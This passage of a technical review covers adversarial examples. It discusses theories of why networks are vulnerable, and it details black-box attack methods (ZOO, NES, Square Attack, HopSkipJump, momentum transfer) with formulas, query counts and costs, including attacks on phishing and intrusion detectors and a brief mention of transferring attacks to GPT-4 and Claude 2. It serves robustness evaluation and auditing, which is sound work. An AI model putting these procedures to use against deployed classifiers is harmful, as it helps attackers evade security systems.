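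Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, so the data must play some part in the vulnerability. However, at ε = 0.5 this network had less than a third of the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained one.

For the second kind of dataset, they used PGD to change each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, every image looked mislabelled. They chose the wrong class at random in one version and always used the next class in the list in the other, so that every cat, for example, was labelled "deer".

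Networks trained on the randomly relabelled images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images, and networks trained on images relabelled by the fixed shift correctly classified 43.7%. Random guessing would get 10% right. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The fixed shift is the harder test because a network that learned only the features people can see would label cats as deer and get almost nothing right. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary images.

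*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether these results could arise because the perturbations also strengthened robust features a little. A linear classifier limited to ten provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly relabelled images, so robust features explain part of that result. After training on the shifted labels, it reached 6.8%, below chance, so the shifted dataset gives cleaner evidence.

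In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unmodified images whose labels were all wrong, and it too generalised to the original test set. Wallace concluded that the experiment with perturbed images was a special case of learning from errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a model's errors reveal its features. If a model has learned that green backgrounds suggest frogs, it will label some pictures of horses on green backgrounds as frogs, and a second model trained on those labels can learn the same association. This seems right, and it helps explain the result without refuting it.

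### Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using features that other networks share. Each step of the attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class and the average loss of ten other networks for the true class. The resulting image fools the target but not the others. At ε = 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as PGD. Only 0.8% of its examples also fooled a newly trained network into choosing the same wrong class, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

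Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. Training on ordinary PGD examples gave 23.7% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, while training on the new examples gave 2.5%. The network trained on the new examples had learned the visible content, and it predicted the shifted label for 75.9% of test images.

A network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile pattern. In another of Nakkiran's experiments, each image was all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

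In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026), Bai, Wang and colleagues inserted rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images, which raised a network's ordinary accuracy from 90.5% to 95.6%. The inserted pixels had the same values in every training image, so they couldn't help to predict the label. Yet white-box attacks at 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero, mainly by changing those pixels. Resetting them after the attack restored accuracy to 86% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. This suggests that training can leave the loss very steep in directions in which the data never vary. The reset isn't a working defence, however, because the attacker didn't take it into account.

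*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such examples exist and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They still argue that fixing the bugs would not make a network robust, because an attacker could still reverse the useful features.

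In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are generally useful. They built robust and non-robust datasets by the same procedure and used them to train networks with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all training methods, including supervised training, was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

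Part of that drop may come from how the datasets were built. Images in the non-robust dataset still look mostly like the random images they started from, so a method that ignores labels will tend to learn content unrelated to the assigned label. The result narrows the original claim without contradicting it, since Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness by how well a feature predicts labels. Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to attack networks trained on the robust datasets, and found robust accuracy of about 19% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This is close to the original 21.9%, but they consider it too low to support the view that robust features are enough.

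For supervised classifiers and standard attacks, then, PGD perturbations do contain patterns that help to predict the labels of new images. It is less clear what those patterns look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than quirks of the dataset. The formal definition of non-robust features doesn't settle this. Nakkiran objects that every dataset has non-robust features by that definition, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real data.

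### How training could produce fragile features

Two theoretical studies follow gradient descent step by step to find where fragile features come from. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) analyses a two-layer ReLU network. Each input combines about k of d possible patterns, where the patterns are mutually orthogonal and k is smaller than √d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths, with all the weights of similar size.

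Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training gives this network nearly perfect accuracy on new inputs but almost no robust accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of length about 1/√k, when the inputs have length about 1. This holds even with unlimited training examples. A second theorem shows that many neurons learn one pattern strongly but also pick up tiny amounts of all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. The mixture builds up because each training step adds a direction that correlates with the label on average, and every pattern has some correlation with the label.

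A numerical example shows why the mixture does no harm until someone attacks. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, of which 25 appear in each input with a strength of 0.2, and a neuron's mixture gives every pattern a small weight β. On an ordinary input, the 25 contributions partly cancel and add up to about β. An attacker with a perturbation of length 0.2 can add 0.002 of every pattern, each with the sign that does the most damage. The contributions then total 10,000 × 0.002 × β, or 20β. The linear account describes the same effect, but the mixture also explains where the many small weights come from.

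Adversarial training removes the mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, in their setting, even training against one-step gradient attacks makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same length. This is possible because a ReLU with a suitable threshold outputs zero for very weak patterns. A linear classifier has no such threshold, and they proved that no linear classifier can be robust to perturbations of that length.

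The proof relies on simplifications, including fixed output weights and thresholds that follow a preset schedule, but the paper's experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 fit the theory. After adversarial training, the weights of most neurons still pointed in nearly the same direction as before, although the robust accuracy of one network, a ResNet-34, had risen from 0% to more than 42%.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, instead assume that each image is made up of patches, and that each patch contains either a robust or a non-robust feature of the image's class, plus noise. Robust features, such as a cat's ears, are strong but appear in few patches, while non-robust features, such as the texture of its fur, are weak but appear in many. According to their main theorems, a two-layer convolutional network learns mostly the non-robust features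 under ordinary training, and adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the robust ones.

The reason is how quickly each feature grows at the start of training. Li and Li use an activation function that rises with the cube of its input near zero, so a feature's early growth depends on the sum, over all the patches containing it, of its strength cubed. Enough weak patches can therefore outweigh a few strong ones. If one robust patch is ten times as strong as each non-robust patch, its cubed strength is 1,000 times as large, and the theorem requires many more than 1,000 non-robust patches. With a ratio of two, it requires many more than eight. The theorem assumes this condition, so its relevance to a real dataset depends on whether weak features are that common there. Li and Li do report experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a dataset of photographed house numbers) that support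 their account of what the networks learn.

### Interference between features in superposition

Another proposal concerns how networks store features. A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 100 features, their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm if few features are active at once.

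An attacker can disrupt one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it. Suppose a feature's direction has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 50 others. Activating each of the 50 by 0.1 raises the reading for the first feature by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although nothing relevant to it has changed in the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that, as superposition formed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and that this vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

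Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and adversarial vulnerability affect each other. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 activations and reconstruct them, and varied how often each feature appeared. Rarer features led to more superposition and more vulnerability, except for a dip when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they trained the same kind of network adversarially, superposition fell.

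Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-size network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, on several versions of ResNet-18. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust versions, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less superposition. That is plausible, but activations that vary less would also be easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351.

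In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the attacks themselves. In their simplest network, one linear layer compresses the input into a few activations, and a second computes one logit per class from them. They derived the most damaging ℓ2 perturbation from the overlaps between class directions and compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

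That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two logits, which PGD follows anyway. In a more informative second test, the network had enough activations to keep all the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the prediction also altered the correct answer.

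Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the logits that all the information had to pass through. If interference shapes an attack, the overlaps between class directions should predict how much the perturbation raises or lowers the logits of classes other than the attack's target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two activations, but accuracy on ordinary images was only 59%. With ten activations, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought the correlation back up to 0.79 without a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. In the networks that classified CIFAR-10 well, overlap between class directions explained little of the attacks'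 structure, though features in earlier layers may also overlap.

### What the accounts predict about adversarial training and transfer

The accounts can all be true of the same network, but they imply different effects of adversarial training on it and different reasons why an attack on one model often fools another.

| Account | What adversarial training changes | Why attacks transfer |
|---|---|---|
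| Linear | Shrinks the weights or makes the network less linear | Models trained on the same task learn similar weights |
| Non-robust features | Stops the network from relying on fragile patterns | Models pick up the same patterns from the data |
| Feature purification | Removes a small mixture from each neuron | The mixtures depend on the data, and hardly at all on the random starting weights |
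| Patch model of Li and Li | Strengthens robust features and suppresses the others | Models would favour the same common, weak features |
| Superposition | Reduces the overlap between features | Similar data lead to similar arrangements of features |

The two theories of learning disagree most clearly about adversarial training. Allen-Zhu and Li expect the network to keep nearly all of each neuron's weights, whereas Li and Li expect a large shift from one kind of feature to another. The CIFAR-10 measurements favour the first view, but those networks had ordinary training before adversarial training began. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained an MNIST network adversarially and found that its weights differed markedly from an ordinary network's and were easier to interpret.

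The accounts also differ on why robust networks tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. If adversarial training discards useful but fragile patterns, the network loses information about the label. If the training reduces superposition, the network can represent fewer features, and a larger network might recover some of the lost accuracy.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy computed attacks on a deep network and tested them on two shallow models, one linear and one strongly non-linear. On images that fooled both the deep network and the model being tested, the linear model chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time and the non-linear model did so 54.3% of the time, which fits the linear account. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the easiest to fool with attacks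 transferred from the original network, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

Other results suggest that learning the same task isn't enough for attacks to transfer between networks. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between architectures when all the networks were trained with supervision, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. In small networks studied by Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the input features were independent and each network arranged them differently, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements.

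Nakkiran's adversarial examples depend on peculiarities of a single network, so they almost never transfer to other networks. An attacker with white-box access to that network succeeded on nearly every image, but an evaluator who tested it only with attacks computed on other models would be unlikely to find these examples.

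## Deciding whether gradient access is needed

Someone without a model's parameters can still look for adversarial examples by computing them on a substitute model and submitting them to the target. They can also query the target many times and learn from its outputs, which may include a score for every class or only a label. Evaluators who have the parameters sometimes need these methods too, because some models have no useful gradients.

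### Transfer from a substitute model

A transfer attack can work without querying the target, but it may exploit peculiarities of the substitute, as Nakkiran's examples did by design. A stronger attack can make this worse. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that examples from an iterative form of FGSM transferred less well than those from the single-step form.

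Adding momentum to the iterative attack helps. In the method that *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced, the attacker scales each new gradient so that its absolute values add up to 1, adds it to a running total of the earlier ones, and steps along the sign of the total:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹) ).

The momentum attack keeps a running total of scaled gradients, and μ sets how much of that total carries over to the next step. If μ is 1 and the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 0.5, then −0.4, then 0.5, plain PGD would move the value up, down and up again. The running totals are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, all positive, so the momentum attack moves it up every time. A direction that persists over several steps is less likely to reflect a local peculiarity of the substitute model.

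Attackers can also average the logits of several substitutes and attack the average. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* compares this to training a model on more data, because an example that fools many models is more likely to fool a new one. The momentum method won both the targeted and the untargeted attack tracks of a contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

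Success depends heavily on the substitute models. According to *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021), the best earlier momentum attack fooled unseen models less than 52% of the time on average. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) combined momentum with input transformations and an ensemble of four networks, and reports an average success rate of 98.6%, which it describes as basically white-box performance. That average includes the four networks whose gradients the attack used. On the three networks outside the ensemble, the attack succeeded 95.0% to 98.0% of the time.

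Transfer attacks work less well against robustly trained models. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) tested one adversarially trained classifier with AutoAttack in three ways. The classifier's accuracy was above 99.4% on unaltered images and 94.94% when the attack used the classifier's own gradients. It was 97.28% on examples computed for a second adversarially trained network, which differed only in its random starting weights, and 98.47% on examples computed for an ordinary network. Even the examples from the closely matched network caused only about half as many new errors as the white-box attack, and those from the ordinary network caused about a fifth as many.

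*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found a similar gap in medical imaging models. On convolutional networks, white-box attacks succeeded about 93% to 94% of the time and transfer attacks 76% to 79%. On vision transformers, the rates were at least 99.5% and 91% to 93%. But none of these rates changed much when the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255, so the attacks may have stalled, and the true white-box rate on the convolutional networks could be higher.

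### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient and then proceed roughly as a white-box attacker would. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used finite differences, changing one input value at a time by 0.0001 in each direction. This takes two queries per value, so estimating the full gradient for a 299 × 299 pixel colour image takes 536,406 queries.

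ZOO estimates only part of the gradient in each iteration. It picks 128 input values at random, estimates the slope for each with two queries (256 in total), and updates those values. On large images, it first searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the image. It can later switch to finer grids and concentrate on the regions where earlier changes were largest.

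Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared ZOO with a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label. The target was an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Time per image | Chosen wrong label | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, white-box | 100% | 0.20 min | 100% | 0.16 min |
| ZOO | 100% | 3.43 min | 96.8% | 3.95 min |
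| Carlini and Wagner, on a substitute | 25.3% | 0.47 min | 5.3% | 0.49 min |

ZOO's perturbations were only slightly larger than the white-box attack's. On ImageNet, however, they were about three times as long, and ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of images, using up to 384,000 queries per image, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them. The poor transfer results are weak evidence about transfer in general, because the researchers started the substitute's training from only 150 images.

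Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed far fewer queries because they changed all the input values together. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws n random directions u₁ to uₙ, queries the target on both sides of the image along each one, and averages:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ uᵢ · [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)].

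Here P is the probability that the target assigns to the attacker's chosen class, and σ is the size of the random change. The estimate moves towards directions that raise P and away from those that lower it. The attacker then takes a PGD step along the sign of ĝ. The estimate is noisy, but PGD needs only a roughly correct direction. On an undefended ImageNet network at ε = 0.05, the attack produced the chosen label for 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. ZOO's method of differences would use more than 40 times that many queries to estimate a single full gradient.

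### Searching at random instead

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, also use scores but make no attempt to estimate a gradient. The ℓ∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour goes up or down by the full ε at random. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. Set the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε, with one random sign for each colour.
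3. Query the target and calculate the margin.
4. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.

The square covers 5% of the image at first and shrinks on a fixed schedule. The attack stops as soon as the label changes. Every pixel value is changed by the maximum the budget allows, except those that reach 0 or 1, so the attack doesn't use queries on small changes.

The shape matters because a convolutional layer combines neighbouring pixels, and a solid square shifts many of these combinations as far as possible. On an undefended ResNet-50, changing squares with one sign per colour took 73 queries on average, while changing the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own sign, took 401. With a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of images for each of three undefended ImageNet networks. For one of them, the median was 1 query, so the starting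 stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

### Using labels alone

When a target returns only a label, an attacker can't tell whether changes to an image are helping until the label changes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) therefore starts with an image that the target already misclassifies, such as the original mixed with heavy noise, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

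Each round begins with a binary search along the line between the current image and the original, to find a point just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where the label changes. The attack then makes about 100 small random changes to that point and queries the model on each result. It averages the changes, counting those that keep the wrong label as positive and those that restore the right one as negative. Near the boundary, this average points roughly along the gradient, away from the correct class. The attack takes a step in this direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and starts the next round.

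On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump's adversarial images were a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 from the originals after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. The ℓ∞ version brought roughly 70% of images within 8/255 of the originals after 1,000 queries. When the attacker chooses the label the network should output, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright say that 5,000 to 10,000 queries match Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which has an average ℓ2 distance of 0.33. However, they compare a median with an average, and a few difficult images can raise an average without affecting the median. But on ImageNet, the white-box attack reached a chosen label at a distance of 0.96, while HopSkipJump was still at 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

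### Cost per step and cost per success

A gradient step takes about as much computation as two forward passes, twice as much as a query, but it gives the attacker a slope for every input value instead of a few scores or a single label. The total computation for a successful attack depends on the number of steps or queries, which varies enormously with the attacker's goal and the type of output the target returns. The table compares query attacks at ε = 0.05 on undefended ImageNet networks of the same type, Inception v3.

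| Target returns | Attack | Goal | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | Square Attack | Any wrong label | 99.7% | 24 |
| All scores | NES | Chosen label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top score only | NES, adapted | Chosen label | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | NES, adapted | Chosen label | 90% | 2.7 million |

For the untargeted attack, gradient access saves little. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD needed a median of three steps on another undefended ImageNet network, with a smaller perturbation budget. Those steps take about as much compute as six forward passes. Square Attack typically needs a few dozen queries, which is hardly more in absolute terms, although difficult images raise its mean to 197.

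Query counts also overstate the difference in computing time, because a graphics card can process many queries at once. One ZOO iteration uses 128 times as many forward passes as a gradient step, yet the ZOO attack on CIFAR-10 took only about 17 times as long as the white-box attack. An outsider may also have to pay for queries and stay within a rate limit. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues cite an image-recognition service that charged $2.40 per thousand queries in 2018. At that price, the median NES attack would cost about $28 if the service returned all the scores and about $6,500 if it returned only labels. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright cite a limit of 1,800 requests per minute on Google's vision service. Under that limit, the 2.7 million queries of the label-only attack would take 25 hours, and the service might notice so many similar images.

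Robust training makes attacks succeed less often and greatly widens the gap in computation between attacks with and without gradients. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, the longest PGD attack reduced accuracy to 89.3%, using the equivalent of about 4,000 forward passes per image. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced it to 88.25% without gradients, close to the best white-box result of 88.13%, but they allowed 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, so an image that resisted every run took a million queries. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) tested its own search method on this network with the same total number of queries and found that longer runs often succeeded.

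On a second robust MNIST network, Square Attack left 92.58% accuracy, lower than the 93.33% left by the best white-box attack. So query attacks can match or beat gradient attacks on robust models, at least on small images, if the evaluator can run enough queries. With fewer queries, they can make a model look safer than it is. *FrameShield* (2025), which trains a detector of unusual events in video, reports that 1,000 steps of PGD reduced the detector's performance more than NES and another query method did. The researchers take this as evidence that the training also protects against more realistic attackers. They may be right, but the same result would appear if the query attacks had searched less thoroughly.

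### Models without useful gradients

Many security products use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, and its output depends only on which group, or leaf, the input ends up in. XGBoost, a common tree method, adds the outputs of many small trees, and a random forest averages the outputs of many trees. In both cases the score is piecewise constant, meaning it stays flat until some feature crosses a threshold and then jumps.

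Finite differences fail on a score that is constant between thresholds. Suppose the score is 0.3 when feature a is below 0.5 and −0.2 when a is above 0.5, and a negative score changes the label. At a = 0.42, changing a by 0.0001 in either direction leaves the score at 0.3. The estimated slope is zero and gives the attack no direction, even though raising a by 0.1 would change the label. Square Attack can cross thresholds because it makes large changes from the start, and it only has to compare the scores before and after each change.

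*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, the July 2026 study of cybersecurity classifiers, measured the effect on four datasets. Its robustness index is the average accuracy over perturbation budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The results for XGBoost were as follows.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Index, ZOO | Index, HopSkipJump | Index, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
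| Network intrusion (UNSW-NB15) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

An evaluator who ran only ZOO would have concluded that XGBoost was almost immune. The attacks had unequal numbers of queries, but this can't explain ZOO's failure, because ZOO had at least 220 per budget and Square Attack had 150. Raising ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 on the phishing data also had no effect on the index. HopSkipJump's weaker results are harder to interpret, since its eight rounds of 20 random changes are far fewer than it usually gets.

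ZOO did better against random forests, with indices between 0.65 and 0.92, which the researchers attribute to smoother decision boundaries. A forest's score is also piecewise constant, but averaging many deep trees produces many small jumps, so a finite difference is presumably more likely to cross one. Square Attack was still stronger on all four datasets, with indices between 0.18 and 0.79.

The researchers then used Square Attack to generate extra training data, equal to a quarter of the original set. On the phishing data, this raised XGBoost's index under Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755 and hardly changed its ordinary accuracy. It lowered the random forest's index from 0.769 to 0.720, perhaps because the training budget was too large for a model that was already moderately robust.

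These figures are for attacks on tables of features, and some of the altered rows couldn't come from real traffic. For example, the attacks changed byte counts and packet counts independently, although each limits the other. White-box access would still help against a tree model, because an attacker who can read the thresholds knows which ones they can cross.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

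Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that much research on adversarial examples overlooks this. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also ran the study of a commercial phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues describe. Most of the pages the detector had trouble classifying were unlike anything in its training data, and the deliberate tricks they found in a smaller sample had been known for decades.

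Apruzzese and colleagues use Facebook's spam detection to explain why even query attacks can be impractical. The system has four layers, and the first are meant to stop attacks at scale, such as long series of queries. Its verdict draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may never learn which message triggered it. They conclude that attackers have to defeat a whole system, of which the model is one part. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise object that researchers often study models in isolation.

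Apruzzese and colleagues infer from a 2021 contest that query counts alone are a poor measure of the resources an attack requires, because they leave out people's time and expertise. Contestants had to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, and found that only three gave a cost in money.

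Their evidence shows that simple methods often work, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because successful attackers have no reason to report their methods and the altered input may not reveal them. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, and in their slides they answer the title's question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Later papers add little independent evidence. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite work by Apruzzese and co-authors for the claim that attackers don't use gradients. The 2026 paper does add that outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector and that the detector's features constrain one another.

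Whether an attacker needs gradients also depends on the target. The attack in *Raze to the Ground* (2023) altered the code of phishing pages without changing their appearance or function, and defeated several machine-learning detectors with 30 queries. Gradients were unnecessary there. In other cases they are easy to get. Developers publish the weights of many models, and a company that builds a product on one of these gives every attacker nearly white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed language models, were developed with white-box access to an open model and then transferred to the closed ones.

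The attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses the gradient to pick promising changes and then tries out many of them. The paper also considers an attacker who doesn't use gradients, who could pick changes at random and keep the best. This is the same kind of search, but the changes it tries are less well chosen. A defence that works only because attackers lack gradients therefore doesn't make the model robust, though it does make attacks take more effort, and Apruzzese and colleagues consider such defences worthwhile.

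### What auditors need

An attacker needs only one input that works, found by whatever method takes the least effort, while an auditor wants to know how many inputs would work and has to draw some conclusion about those that the attacks did not find. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors therefore need white-box access even to systems that the public can only query. They describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones, because these attacks estimate gradients that an auditor with white-box access could compute directly.

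Casper and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of access reveal different failures. Black-box attacks on language models often produce readable text, while gradient searches produce strings that look like nonsense to people and that human testers and query searches would be unlikely to find. White-box auditors can also perturb a model's internal activations, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger through the input. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods, including prompts written by people, are competitive against language models, and they recommend combining black-box and white-box methods.

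*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that black-box audits work on any type of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and show how the system behaves in practice. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit but leaves open when auditors need more. Queries to a finished product test the model together with any filters around it, while an auditor who receives only the model may miss a filter that blocks the attack, or a flaw in that filter.

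Developers worry mainly that white-box audits will leak the weights. Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which auditors could run gradient attacks and other white-box tools on the developer's servers without copying the weights. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model. The interface would need to restrict access to some internal quantities, such as the products of weights and activations, because they might let someone reconstruct the model. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements, as nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already do.

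### When each kind of access is enough

An evaluator with any kind of access can prove that a model is not robust on a given image, because a valid adversarial example counts however it was found. For an undefended image classifier, a few hundred queries per image that return the model's scores are usually enough to find one. Labels alone are enough if the evaluator can make thousands of queries per image, unless the images are large and the attack must produce a particular wrong label.

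A transfer attack is the natural test when the target limits queries or gives no feedback, provided the evaluator has good substitute models. If the attack succeeds, keeping the model secret does not protect it. The evaluator learns little from a failed attack, because attacks built on even a near-identical substitute missed about half of the errors in the robust classifier described above.

For tree ensembles and other models with piecewise-constant scores, score queries and random search are enough to expose serious weaknesses, and an evaluator should not rely on finite differences. An evaluator can fall back on labels, but this takes more queries than the July 2026 study allowed.

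Testing a claim that a differentiable model is robust requires gradient access. Adversarial training also requires it in practice, because the attack is repeated on every training image, and thousands of queries per image would take too much computation. Even with gradients, an evaluator should also run at least one query attack, as AutoAttack does by including Square Attack. If the query attack finds more errors, the gradients may be misleading.

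## Choosing the loss and search rule for a stronger test

PGD follows the gradient of whatever loss the evaluator chooses, usually the cross-entropy used in training. Raising this loss tends to change the predicted label. On some models, the choice of loss changes the measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. The search rule, which sets the step size and where each step starts, usually matters less.

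### High loss without a wrong label

Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's softmax probability, but the model misclassifies an image only when another class has a higher probability. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with two altered versions of one image, both within 8/255 of the original.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
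| Share of the strongest wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Predicted label | Correct | Wrong |

Version A has the higher loss, but the model still classifies it correctly because eight other classes split the remaining 49.5%. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct label because the true class has more than half the probability, and a loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong label because the true class has less than a tenth. Between these values, the label can be right or wrong.

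The gradient of the cross-entropy explains how an attack ends up at a point like Version A. Writing pᵢ for the share of class i and zᵢ for its logit, it is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes.

The attack therefore pushes up every wrong class in proportion to its share. In Version A, the strongest wrong class receives only 29% of this weight, although it is closest to overtaking the true class.

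Liu and colleagues measured how often PGD fails despite reaching a higher loss than a successful attack, by comparing it with three other attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On a ResNet-18, PGD failed on 173 to 213 images where another attack succeeded, and the loss on PGD's versions was 0.1 to 0.2 higher on average. Across all their comparisons, they put the rate at 1.5% to 3%. They seem to have counted every image on which PGD failed and the other attack succeeded. Because the reported loss difference is an average, PGD's version may not have had the higher loss on every one of those images, so the true rate may be somewhat lower.

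### When the gradient rounds to zero

Cross-entropy fails more completely on very confident models. When the true class's probability is almost 1 and the others are almost 0, every term in the gradient is almost 0. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so it can work with tiny values, but limited numerical precision can round them to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the input stops changing.

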